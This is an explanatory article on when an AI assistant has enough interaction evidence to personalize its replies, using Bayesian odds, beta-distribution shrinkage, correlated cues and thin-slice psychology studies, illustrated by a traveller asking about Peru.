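# How much interaction evidence an assistant needs before personalizing to inferred user preferences

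## What it means to personalize to an inferred preference

An AI assistant personalizes when it gives a user a different answer from its *default response*, the answer it would give a stranger with the same request. Some users say how they want the answer to differ. In other cases, the assistant relies on an inferred preference, a guess about what the user wants based on *interaction evidence*, meaning everything it can learn from the user's messages, choices, corrections and stored history.

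Suppose someone planning a trip sends three messages in a new chat: "visa for peru?", "how long does it take", and "cheapest way to cusco". The assistant has answered each with several paragraphs and must decide whether to shorten all its later answers. The user may prefer short answers, or may just be typing on a phone, writing in a second language, or starting with small questions. The fourth message might be about coping with the altitude, and a short answer to that could leave out an important warning.

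People who send short messages can have very different tastes in replies. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark of how much a user would like a model's conversation, includes people who always want brief replies, always want elaborate ones, want a moderate length whatever the topic, or favour matching the other speaker. Any of them could have typed those three questions. If the user wants matching, the assistant should shorten its answers now and lengthen them as soon as the user writes more.

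*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies length as an interaction preference. Interaction preferences concern how an assistant communicates, how much it explains, when it acts on its own and how it asks for missing information, whereas content preferences concern things like a favourite cuisine. Under the paper's definitions, a terse reply gives the answer in the first sentence and adds at most one supporting point, while a detailed reply adds at least two kinds of support, such as background and a caveat. Switching from detailed to terse replies can therefore remove the caveat as well as the padding.

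### Stated and inferred preferences

If the traveller had written "keep your answers short", the assistant would have a *stated preference*, one the user has expressed in words. An *inferred preference* is an unstated one that the assistant guesses from behaviour, wording or background facts. Much of the research literature calls these explicit and implicit preferences. Explicit signals are informative, but users supply few of them, which is why systems so often rely on inference, according to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

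The line between stated and inferred preferences is less sharp than the names suggest. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents each of 1,000 preferences in three ways. The user states the preference in a single sentence, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options the assistant has listed, or mentions it in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else. In the third case, the user has put the preference into words but not as an instruction. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) includes an even less direct form, a preference that an assistant can recover only by combining several separate sessions.

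An assistant may still have to make an inference when a user states something plainly. Zhao and colleagues point out that if someone says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, the assistant has to connect the two remarks to know to leave out the jazz clubs. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, gives "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit preference, because it makes local suggestions relevant. The assistant is inferring that preference from a fact about where the user lives. A person about to move to Chicago could write the same sentence but want restaurants in Chicago.

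In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) consider a visitor to Mumbai who avoids spicy food but doesn't mention it when asking for restaurants. The visitor could state every preference in the request, or the assistant could either ask for all of them before answering or draw them out over several turns. The researchers regard the first two options as rarely realistic because people seldom recall everything relevant in advance.

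What people say about themselves is also imperfect evidence of their preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and helpfulness, mattered to them, and then rated actual answers. These general priorities did not predict how much weight a person's ratings gave to length. Written requests for shorter or longer answers did track that weight, even when made in earlier conversations. In the traveller's case, this suggests that one concrete remark about length is better evidence than a broad self-description, though it doesn't show whether the traveller wanted only that answer to be shorter or every answer.

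### Lasting preferences, passing wishes and facts about a person

A user who wants short answers today because they are in a hurry may want long ones on Sunday. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who orders oat milk for one delivery only. The assistant must get the quantity exactly right, but must not conclude that the household usually wants oat milk. A gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. Users can also tell the assistant to stop using a preference, and it must then stop even if they still hold that preference.

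*MemBubble* (2026) provides a working test for sorting memories from real conversations. A memory counts as a clear and stable preference only if it records a like, a dislike or a criterion for choosing. Passing moods, one-off requests for help and bare facts about someone's background don't count. By that standard, the traveller's three questions are requests for help and contain no preference. The only hint about length is in how the traveller asked them.

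*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) separates interests that a user keeps returning to from interests that fade and from "bursty" ones, which appear once or briefly. A burst might reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest. An assistant can't tell which on the day it happens, though later interactions may show whether the interest lasted.

Assistants store many attributes, such as age, occupation and home town, that are not preferences. The test profiles in *BenchPreS* (2026) hold about 152 entries each, of which five are preferences. Inferring a preference from an attribute takes a further guess. The computer scientist Elaine Rich built an early book recommender, Grundy, that made such guesses, and she describes it in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). When a user typed the name John, Grundy inferred that he was a man, and from that it predicted that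 he would like fast plots, have a fairly high tolerance for violence and dislike romance. The name is fairly good evidence that the user is a man, but the accuracy of the predicted tastes depends on how closely he resembles other men.

The *base rate* of a preference is how common it is in the user's population or group, and it is a natural starting point when an assistant knows nothing else. *Individuating information* is evidence about this particular person, such as John saying that he loved a certain romance. *Over-inference* is making claims about a user that go beyond what the evidence supports, such as deciding from three short messages that the traveller is a busy executive.

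### How an assistant comes to hold a guess

The simplest way to personalize doesn't require recording a preference such as "likes short answers". A language model receives the conversation so far as input each time it writes a reply, so the traveller's clipped wording can directly influence the answer to the fourth question. That influence ends with the conversation unless some other mechanism saves the preference.

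Stored memory is such a mechanism. ChatGPT gained it in April 2024. The system wrote a short note when a cue in the conversation was strong enough, and could add that note to the model's input in later chats. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, gives "User prefers concise answers" as a typical entry. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes from data donated by ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. They detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some phrased differently, but hardly enough to reverse the result.

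A note of this kind omits most of the information needed to judge it. Lu and colleagues observe that ordinary memory systems store a disposition confirmed over many interactions in the same form as a single chance observation. "User prefers concise answers" reads the same whether it is based on three messages or three hundred. They address this by attaching to each claim its evidence, the situations it covers, and whether it still holds. Rich proposed something similar in 1979. Her system, Grundy, stored a confidence rating for each item in its user model and the reasons for believing it, because she expected the inferences to conflict.

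An assistant can also build a profile from the whole record of a person's past behaviour. In a simple recommender, the profile may just be the set of items the user has chosen before. ChatGPT's version, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, is a background process that reads past chats and keeps a running summary. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary, which he describes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). It had a section on the responses he was presumed to prefer and, among the technical data, his average message length. So if a user tends to write short messages, the model could receive that information at the start of every new chat.

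The remaining route is to train a model that turns the person's history into a user embedding, a list of numbers that a system can use to predict what the person will choose next. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of search and recommendation, describes versions that split these numbers into a stable part for lasting taste and a local part for current interests. The numbers can predict well and still be unreadable, so the user has no sentence to find and correct. Users can at least correct written memories, although according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that ChatGPT shows them does not include everything it can draw on.

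### Acting too early and acting too late

*Premature personalization* means tailoring a response to an inferred preference before the evidence justifies the risk of being wrong. If the assistant shortens everything after three messages and the traveller wanted detail, the traveller misses useful information and may not notice, because omissions are harder to see than excess length. The mistake can also go uncorrected. Rich remarked that people who hold a stereotype tend to overlook evidence against it. Similarly, an assistant that only gives short answers never finds out how this user would have responded to a long one.

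While an assistant waits to personalize, a user who wants short replies must skim each long one or keep asking for a shorter version. Li and colleagues argue that such mismatches accumulate into a lasting burden even when the assistant completes every task correctly. They add that an assistant's defaults suit an average user, so the burden of waiting falls mostly on people with unusual preferences. Whether the assistant personalizes too early or too late, the company that runs it is affected later and indirectly, when users complain or leave.

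*Over-personalization* is a different fault: using personal information, even if correct, where it does not belong. Willison likes pictures of dogs in pelican costumes but does not want that to affect his prompts when he is trying to work, and more evidence that he likes them would not solve this problem. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats using a preference as a separate decision, in which the assistant either applies what it has inferred or suppresses it because it is irrelevant or unsuitable to the current request.

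The assistant has more choices than to act on its guess or ignore it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish five strategies, which the traveller's case can illustrate:

- *Exploit*: act on the preference, here by keeping answers short from now on.
- *Elicit*: ask for what is missing, such as how much detail the user wants.
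- *Confirm*: check the guess itself ("Shall I keep these brief?").
- *Hedge*: avoid full commitment, for example with a short answer and an offer of a longer one.
- *Recalibrate*: change course once new evidence contradicts the old, as when the user writes "more detail please".

Asking users what they prefer burdens them, even if it seems safer than inferring it. Rich pointed out in *Users are individuals* (1983) that people don't want to answer a long series of questions before they can do what they came to do, especially if they rarely use the system.

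### Why no fixed number of interactions will do

Preferences differ in how widely they apply, which is one reason a fixed rule such as "personalize after ten messages" is hard to set. If a user mentions a severe peanut allergy once, that is enough for the assistant to leave peanuts out of every later recipe. The preferred length of a response depends more on the situation. In the studies that Li and colleagues review, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when they were dining alone. Even an assistant that knows a user well may therefore need to know whether they are dining alone before it decides how much to write.

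Cues also differ in strength. A cue's strength is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it appears among people who have the preference than among people who lack it. If people who prefer long answers type tersely almost as often as people who prefer short ones, terse typing is weak evidence, and a single "too long, just the answer" outweighs many terse messages. Three messages from one sitting are not three separate pieces of evidence, because the same circumstances, such as typing on a phone on a train, may explain them all. They form what psychologists call a *thin slice*, a sample of behaviour lasting under five minutes from which others judge the person. Three short messages from three different weeks would be better evidence.

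How sure an assistant should be before acting on an inferred preference also depends on the stakes. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, describes a hypothetical home assistant that suggests a lighting change the first time, then adjusts the lights by itself once it has repeatedly seen what the user likes in that situation. A lighting change is easy to undo, but an assistant would need to be surer before sending a message or placing an order. This requirement is usually expressed as a *confidence threshold*, the probability above which the assistant acts on an inferred preference instead of asking or using the default. A threshold is useful only if the assistant has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the guesses it holds at 80% confidence turn out right.

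Rich proposed in 1983 that the effort a system spends on establishing a fact about a user should be roughly proportional to how long the fact will stay useful. By that reasoning, the assistant needs less evidence to shorten its next reply to the traveller than to save "User prefers concise answers" in a memory that will shape conversations for months. Shortening the next reply, with an offer to say more, risks little, and the user can easily reverse it. Saving the preference on the basis of the traveller's three messages risks much more.

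## How evidence should change a guess about one user

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If 5% of users want every answer kept short, the odds that a new user is one of them are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

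*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose the traveller asking about Peru gives a cue that is four times as common among people who want short answers as among everyone else (a likelihood ratio of 4). The odds that the traveller wants short answers rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Each further cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 4 again if it is independent of the others.

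| Cues seen | If 5% of users hold the preference | If 20% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 77% | 94% | 98% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% | over 99% |

After two cues, an assistant can be 94% sure that a user has a preference held by half of all users, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right in inferring one held by only 5%. People often neglect how common a trait is when they judge each other.

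The strength of the cues matters just as much. Raising the probability from 5% to at least 90% takes four cues with a likelihood ratio of 4, but thirteen with a ratio of 1.5. A single remark like "too long, just the answer" might have a ratio of 100, which would raise the probability from 5% to 84%.

Evidence against a preference works the same way, with a ratio below 1. If 80% of the messages from people who like short answers are terse, and 20% of everyone else's are, a terse message has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a long one has a ratio of 1/4, so one cancels the other. When a cue is rare, its absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose 4% of people who like short answers complain about length in a given chat, and 1% of other people do. A complaint again has a ratio of 4, but the absence of a complaint has a ratio of 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, so the assistant learns almost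 nothing from it.

The assistant needs the likelihood ratio for all of this, and someone has to measure it by comparing users who have the preference with users who lack it. Errors in the ratio compound with each message. If the assistant uses a ratio of 4 for terse typing when the true ratio is 1.5, then after three terse messages it will put the probability of the rare preference at 77% when it should be 15%.

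### Weighing many possible users at once

The rule also works when there are many preferences to infer at once. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated booking assistant that watches a user choose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user may have a strong preference, a weak preference or no preference about each feature, which makes 624 possible sets of preferences.

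The assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it shifts probability towards the users who would have made that choice. It never settles on the single most likely user, because that guess might turn out to be wrong in the next round. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one choice and 81% of the time after five, which is the best any system could be expected to do on the same evidence. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

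Most of the 2024 and 2025 language models that the researchers tested barely improved after the first choice. Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, many of them wrong, helped more than training on the user's true choices. Gemma 2 9B reached 76% after five choices when trained on the guesses and 61% when trained on the true choices. Presumably it learned from the guesses how unsure to be at each stage.

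*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same trained models. The model trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. Agreement stayed steady when one of the user's five choices was random, but fell when three were.

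Real users don't come from a list of 624, so *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses past users as the list. Its system gives them equal weight at first. Each time the new user compares two designs, it applies Bayes' rule to give more weight to past users who would have answered the same way. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also learns from the population which preferences tend to go together, so an answer about one preference can change the guess about another that the user has never mentioned.

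### Repeated choices and the pull of the average

Liking short answers is often a matter of degree. One user may pick the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and another 60%. A *beta distribution* can describe how that share varies across users. It has two settings, a and b, which act like choices the assistant has already seen: a in favour of the option and b against it. If the user then favours the option in k out of n choices, the estimated chance that the next choice will favour it too is:

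*(a + k) / (a + b + n)*

This is a weighted average of the user's own record, k/n, and the population average, a/(a + b). The user's record has weight n/(n + a + b).

Suppose the traveller has picked the short answer all three times. Under Beta(2,2), which describes a population where most people are somewhere in the middle, the estimate is 5/7, or 0.71. Under Beta(0.5,0.5), where most people want short answers either almost always or almost never, the estimate is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The population average is one half in both cases, but the traveller's own choices get 43% of the weight under Beta(2,2) and 75% under Beta(0.5,0.5).

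The sum a + b equals the average variance within one user's choices divided by the variance between users. It is small when users differ a lot and each one is consistent, so a few choices are enough. If users are similar and each one is inconsistent, the sum is large, and three identical choices may well be chance. For a user who always picks the short answer, the estimate reaches 0.9 after 16 choices under Beta(2,2), but after only four under Beta(0.5,0.5).

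A base rate alone is not enough to determine how much a user's choices should change the guess about them. Suppose an option accounts for 5% of all choices. If every user picks it occasionally, as in Beta(1,19), then seeing one user pick it three times out of three raises the estimate for that user to only 17%. If a few users nearly always pick it and the rest hardly ever do, as in Beta(0.05,0.95), the same three choices raise the estimate to 76%. Preferences for the language of answers are probably divided in this second way, whereas most people who like an occasional joke don't want one every time.

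Statisticians call the pull towards the average *shrinkage*. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), every method of estimating one consumer's preferences from a short purchase history relies on it in some form. *Empirical Bayes* methods use data on other people to set the strength of the pull. They measure how much people's records differ, subtract the differences that chance alone would produce, and treat the remainder as real differences between people.

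In the best-known demonstration, which used baseball data, Brad Efron and Carl Morris predicted 18 batters' success rates for the rest of the 1970 season from 45 early attempts by each batter (Albert, 2024, *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*). Moving each batter's early rate 80% of the way towards the group average cut the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022. The early rates got only 20% of the weight, equivalent to an a + b of about 180, because the batters were similar in skill and luck plays a large part in any one attempt.

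Brown ran a larger test on 567 batters from the 2005 season in *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008). Predicting that each batter would repeat his first-half rate was less accurate than predicting the overall average for everyone. The best shrinkage method had about 40% less squared error than the overall average. With only one month of data, though, none of the methods beat the average of the batter's group, either pitchers or other players. An assistant with very little evidence about a user may likewise do best to act on the average preference of similar users.

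Choosing the right group made a large difference in Brown's data, where pitchers averaged 0.153 in the first half of the season and other players 0.255. The groups an assistant can easily identify may be much less useful. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 for the PRISM dataset. They differed in how generously they scored and how much of the scale they used. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could explain these differences. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's baseline scores.

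Raj then estimated each person's scoring habits and shrank the estimates towards the average. The weight on the individual estimate was τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. V falls as ratings accumulate, so this weight behaves like n/(n + a + b). Shrinkage gave 8.58% lower prediction error than treating everyone as average. It beat that baseline from five ratings per person onwards, while individual estimates without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match it.

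At about three ratings, however, shrinkage did worse than the average. That shouldn't happen with the correct weight, so three ratings were probably too few to estimate the method's uncertainty accurately. The correction also didn't change which of two answers the system predicted a person would prefer, since it only adjusted the predicted scores. Raj's result therefore supports shrinkage for estimating an individual, but this version wouldn't help an assistant choose between a short and a long answer.

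### Why ten messages can be worth fewer than two

The table of cues assumes that each one is independent once the user's preference is known. Messages from a single sitting usually aren't. If n observations are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between their errors, then together they are worth this many independent observations:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Ten observations correlated at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent observations. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is generally equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

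Correlation between cues can turn a confident guess into a doubtful one. In the earlier example, four independent cues raised the probability of a rare preference from 5% to 93%. If the cues are correlated at 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent cues. A rough correction is to raise the likelihood ratio of a single cue, which is 4, to the power of 1.6. The combined ratio is then about 9 instead of 256, and the probability is about 33%.

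Messages are more informative when they are spread over separate sittings. If messages within a sitting are correlated at 0.5, nine messages from one sitting are worth 1.8 independent observations, while three messages from each of three unrelated sittings are worth 4.5. An assistant should therefore give more weight to the number of sittings than to the number of messages, though it may have few sittings to draw on. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in PRISM had 5.7 conversations on average.

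The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true value will depend on the cue. Terse messages typed on a train have an obvious shared cause in the train ride, while complaints about the length of three different answers probably have less in common, apart from the preference itself.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

An assistant can be unsure what a user will choose because it has seen too little of the user, or because the user's choices vary. Researchers call these *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. More observations reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

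With a Beta(2,2) prior, the estimated chance that a user will pick the short answer is 0.5 both for a new user and for one who has picked it 50 times out of 100. If each then picks a short answer, the estimate rises to 0.6 for the new user but only to 0.505 for the familiar one. The assistant still has a lot to learn about the new user, whereas it already has good evidence that the familiar user likes short answers about half the time.

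The beta distribution also shows how much an assistant can gain by learning about a user. Before the assistant has seen any of the user's choices, not knowing the user accounts for 1/(1 + a + b) of the variance in the next choice. That share is half under Beta(0.5,0.5) but only a fifth under Beta(2,2), so even unlimited data about a user from the Beta(2,2) population would, on average, leave four-fifths of the variance.

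An assistant can also be fairly sure which way a user leans but much less sure of the user's next choice. With a Beta(2,2) prior, after the traveller picks short answers three times out of three, there is an 89% chance that they pick short answers more often than not, but only a 71% chance that their next pick will be short. An assistant that uses the first figure to predict the next pick will be overconfident.

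Lee and colleagues built a system that stores an uncertainty value alongside its estimate of each user's preferences. In their examples from PRISM, two users both chose consistently, but the uncertainty was much higher for the one with three comparisons than for the one with 19. Two other users had ten comparisons each, and the uncertainty was higher for the one whose choices were spread over five styles of answer than for the one who kept to two. This behaviour is sensible, but because limited data and varied tastes both raise the same number, an assistant can't tell from that number alone whether asking another question would help.

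*Vision*, the paper on assistants that act unprompted, proposes distinguishing between the causes of uncertainty. If a guess rests mainly on what other people like, the paper suggests asking about the user's general preference, such as whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If the assistant knows the general preference but not the situation, it could ask whether the user is working at the screen. If the user's choices stay mixed after plenty of observation, it may be better to accept that they have no single preference. The paper presents these as ideas for future assistants and does not test them.

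Variation that looks random may also have a cause the assistant hasn't recorded. The user who picked the short answer 50 times out of 100 might want short answers on every working day and long ones at weekends. Another hundred choices would leave the overall estimate at one half, but recording the day of the week would let the assistant predict each one. Before treating a user as changeable, an assistant should check whether the choices depend on the task, the device or the time.

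### Where the method fails

The beta formula counts an old choice as heavily as a new one, which is a mistake if the preference has changed. Suppose a user picks short answers 20 times in a row and then starts to want long ones. With a Beta(2,2) prior, the user must pick long answers 21 times before the estimated probability of choosing a short one falls below one half.

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. If the assistant multiplies its past counts by 0.9 each time it sees a new choice, six long answers are enough to reverse the guess. But the evidence can then never add up to more than ten choices, so the estimate will not rise above 0.86 even for a user who has picked short answers for years. How quickly evidence should fade depends on how often the preference changes. Scoring habits in PRISM seem fairly stable. When Raj used people's earlier ratings to predict their later ones, the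 improvement was 7.55%, not much below the 8.58% found when the ratings were split at random.

An assistant for a new product has no past users to learn from, so it might ask a language model what people are likely to want. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tried this in *Agentic-Priors* on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They asked a model questions such as how much a given traveller would pay to save an hour, and turned its answers into a prior. Before any choices were available, the prior raised accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points compared with assuming nothing.

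The model underestimated its own uncertainty. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each answer, and had to make those ranges about 16 times wider before the system could learn properly from users' choices. A prior that is too narrow acts like a very large a + b, so the user's own behaviour hardly changes the guess. For car buyers in China, predictions were worse with the prior than without it on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. In three of the seven datasets, the prior's gain in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice.

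The most damaging prior is one that gives a type of user zero probability, because no evidence can raise it. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a system with two safeguards. The system always reserves some probability for users unlike any it has encountered. It also keeps checking whether what it has learned from the population predicts people's choices better than learning about each person from scratch, and uses the population's patterns only while they do.

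A prior can be right for the population and still be wrong for many people in it. In Raj's study, shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average, improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for the other 28.1%. It harms predictions most for people with unusual tastes, and the pull is strongest for those who have given the least data. Raj warns that if people from under-represented groups tend to supply fewer ratings, the method will pull predictions for them towards the majority's habits.

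How much a choice reveals about a user's preferences depends on the other options available. Arcanjo and colleagues calculate the probability of each choice from all the options on offer, including their prices and travel times. In a model like theirs, choosing a train that is cheaper and faster than the car is weak evidence that the user likes trains, while choosing one that is slower and more expensive is strong evidence. An assistant that records only "chose the train" can't tell these cases apart.

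The same problem arises when the assistant has already started to personalize and offers only short answers. Suppose 90% of people who prefer short answers accept one without comment, and so do 80% of people who would have preferred a long one. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Ten acceptances, even if they were independent, would multiply the odds that the user prefers short answers by about 3. An assistant that treated each acceptance as a cue with a ratio of 4 would multiply the odds by more than a million, and most of its confidence would come from its own earlier decision. It would learn more by occasionally offering both lengths and seeing which the user picks.

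## Experiments on judging people from brief observation

An assistant can apply Bayes' rule to a cue only if someone has measured how much the cue reveals. Psychologists have measured this for decades by showing people a thin slice of a stranger's behaviour and checking what they conclude from it. A few seconds of behaviour can reveal something about a person, but how much depends heavily on what the observers are judging and on whether the researchers average many observers' judgments.

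### The 1992 meta-analysis

The term "thin slice" comes from *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies. Ambady and Rosenthal found nearly 100 candidate studies and kept 44. In each one, judges observed no more than five minutes of each person in total. Their judgments were then compared with an outside standard, such as whether the person was lying, whether a patient was depressed or how a supervisor rated a therapist. People's descriptions of themselves did not count. Some studies used the same participants, so the 44 yielded 38 independent results.

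In a typical study, a group of judges rated short clips for qualities such as warmth or anxiety. The researchers averaged the group's ratings and correlated the averages with the outcome. Across the 38 results, the average correlation was .39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations ranged from .10 to .87. Rosenthal or his former students produced 21 of the results, but the 17 from other laboratories also averaged .39.

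Forty-two of the 44 studies had been published, and journals tend to favour positive findings. Ambady and Rosenthal calculated that it would take 7,110 unpublished studies with null results to make the overall effect statistically insignificant. That makes a true correlation of zero very unlikely, though the average correlation they reported could still be too high.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the judgments account for. For a correlation of .39, that share is about 15%, leaving about 85% unexplained.

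The same paper interprets the correlation of .39 as correct classification "nearly 70% of the time", compared with about 30% without a thin slice. This comparison overstates the benefit of seeing a clip. Both percentages come from a way of displaying correlations that assumes half of all people have the outcome and the judges say "yes" to half of them. With a correlation of .39, the outcome would occur in 69.5% of the "yes" group and 30.5% of the "no" group. The 30% is therefore how often the outcome occurs among people the judges rated low. Someone who had seen no clip would be right 50% of the time by guessing at random.

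Most of the studies did not report how often their judges were right, so the 70% is converted from the correlation of .39. It overstates accuracy for qualities that vary by degree. If the judgments and the outcome both follow a bell curve, and each is split at the middle, judges with a correlation of .39 would place people on the correct side about 63% of the time.

The 70% figure is even more misleading for rare preferences. Suppose judges pick out the 5% of users who seem keenest on short answers, and their ratings correlate at .39 with how keen the users really are. If ratings and keenness again follow bell curves, only about 18% of the users they pick will be among the keenest 5%. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, and close to the 17% that a single cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 gave in the earlier table.

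The meta-analysis found no significant trend in correlation with the length of the slice. The average correlation was .33 for slices under 30 seconds and .45 for slices of four to five minutes, but it rose and fell in between. Ambady and Rosenthal also compared thin slices with much fuller assessments, such as batteries of psychological tests and interviews. The fuller assessments had a median correlation of .31.

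More evidence may still help. Only eight of the 38 results used slices longer than two minutes. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of thin-slice methods, point out that the comparison was between different studies. Those with long slices also differed from those with short ones in whom they filmed and what they asked judges to predict, which could easily hide an effect of length.

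### Silent clips of teachers

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) tested judgments from brief observation of 13 graduate students who taught at a private university. Nine undergraduates watched three silent ten-second clips of each teacher and rated 15 qualities, including confidence, warmth and enthusiasm. The combined rating correlated at .76 with end-of-semester evaluations from the teachers' own students. Adjusting for the teachers' physical attractiveness lowered the correlation only to .74.

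They then repeated the experiment with 13 school teachers and found a correlation of .68 with the principal's ratings. The replication is useful, although the same researchers carried it out and the principal had rated every teacher either 4 or 5 out of 5. Both samples were tiny. With 13 teachers, a correlation of .76 is compatible with a true value from about .36 to .92.

The small samples also limit what the study can show about clip length. When the researchers cut the clips of school teachers from ten seconds to five and then two, the correlation fell from .68 to .47 and then .31. For the university teachers, it fell from .76 to .44, then rose to .71. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 13 teachers are too few to detect even a large drop reliably.

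Much of the accuracy came from averaging. The ratings' reliability, meaning how well they would agree with another set made in the same way, was .85 for the nine judges together but .36 for one judge alone. Given those figures, a typical single judge's ratings would correlate at about .5 with the student evaluations and account for about a quarter of the variation in those evaluations, whereas the group's ratings accounted for 58%.

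### Varying the length directly

In *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall compared different lengths of video within one experiment and scored each judge separately. They filmed students getting acquainted with a stranger for five minutes and chose 30 of the students for others to judge. Each of 334 judges rated ten of these students after watching either the whole conversation or between 5 and 60 seconds of it.

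The researchers compared personality ratings with questionnaires that the student, friends and parents had filled in. They compared intelligence ratings with a written test, and mood ratings with trained observers' coding of the conversation. A judge's accuracy was the correlation between that judge's ratings of the ten students and the students' scores on those measures.

| What the judges rated | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
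|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .34 | .39 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) | .14 | .22 | .29 |
| Openness (curiosity and breadth of interests) | .10 | .16 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .17 | .21 |
| Intelligence | .24 | .24 | .21 |
| Negative mood | .31 | .33 | .28 |
| Positive mood | .06 | .20 | .26 |
| Average | .17 | .28 | .31 |

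On average, judgments were more accurate after longer observation, and most of the gain came within the first minute. Accuracy rose clearly for extraversion and conscientiousness, while the rise for agreeableness fell just short of statistical significance. Judgments of positive mood improved between five and 20 seconds and then levelled off. Judgments of intelligence and negative mood were as accurate after five seconds as after five minutes. The increases for neuroticism and openness could be due to chance, but only 24 judges saw the full five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

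The timing of a clip mattered as well as its length. Judgments of extraversion based on five seconds from the first minute of the conversation had almost no accuracy (a correlation of .02), while those based on five seconds from the third minute had a correlation of .42. For most of the qualities, judgments from the first minute were less accurate than later ones. Carney and colleagues suggest that people are awkward when they first meet and later act more like themselves. Opening messages to an assistant may be unrepresentative for a different reason, because many people start with a quick factual question, as the traveller asking about Peru did.

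A later online experiment with 431 judges had more mixed results. Each judge watched videos of the same eight people, for 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes or five minutes. Longer videos did not make judgments significantly more accurate across all traits combined. Judgments of extraversion again became more accurate with longer videos, while judgments of openness became slightly less accurate. Because there were only eight people to judge, the pattern for any one trait might be different in another group. Some judges may also have stopped paying attention during the longer videos.

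This experiment also distinguished between recognising how a person differs from others and describing an average person, which is roughly right for most people because most are near the average. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, the ratings matched the average person but did not reliably capture what was distinctive about each individual. For agreeableness, longer videos moved the ratings closer to the average person without making judges significantly better at telling people apart. An assistant could make the same mistake if it inferred that a user likes friendly, well-organised answers. The inference would usually be right, but only because most users like such answers, so the assistant would have learned nothing specific to that user.

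Evidence on longer exposures is also mixed. Murphy and Hall describe an experiment in which 25 to 30 minutes of video produced significantly more accurate personality judgments than five to ten minutes. Carney and colleagues report that accuracy rose from .22 to .26. In another experiment in the review, people who had spent three hours with someone judged them no more accurately than people who had spent 50 minutes.

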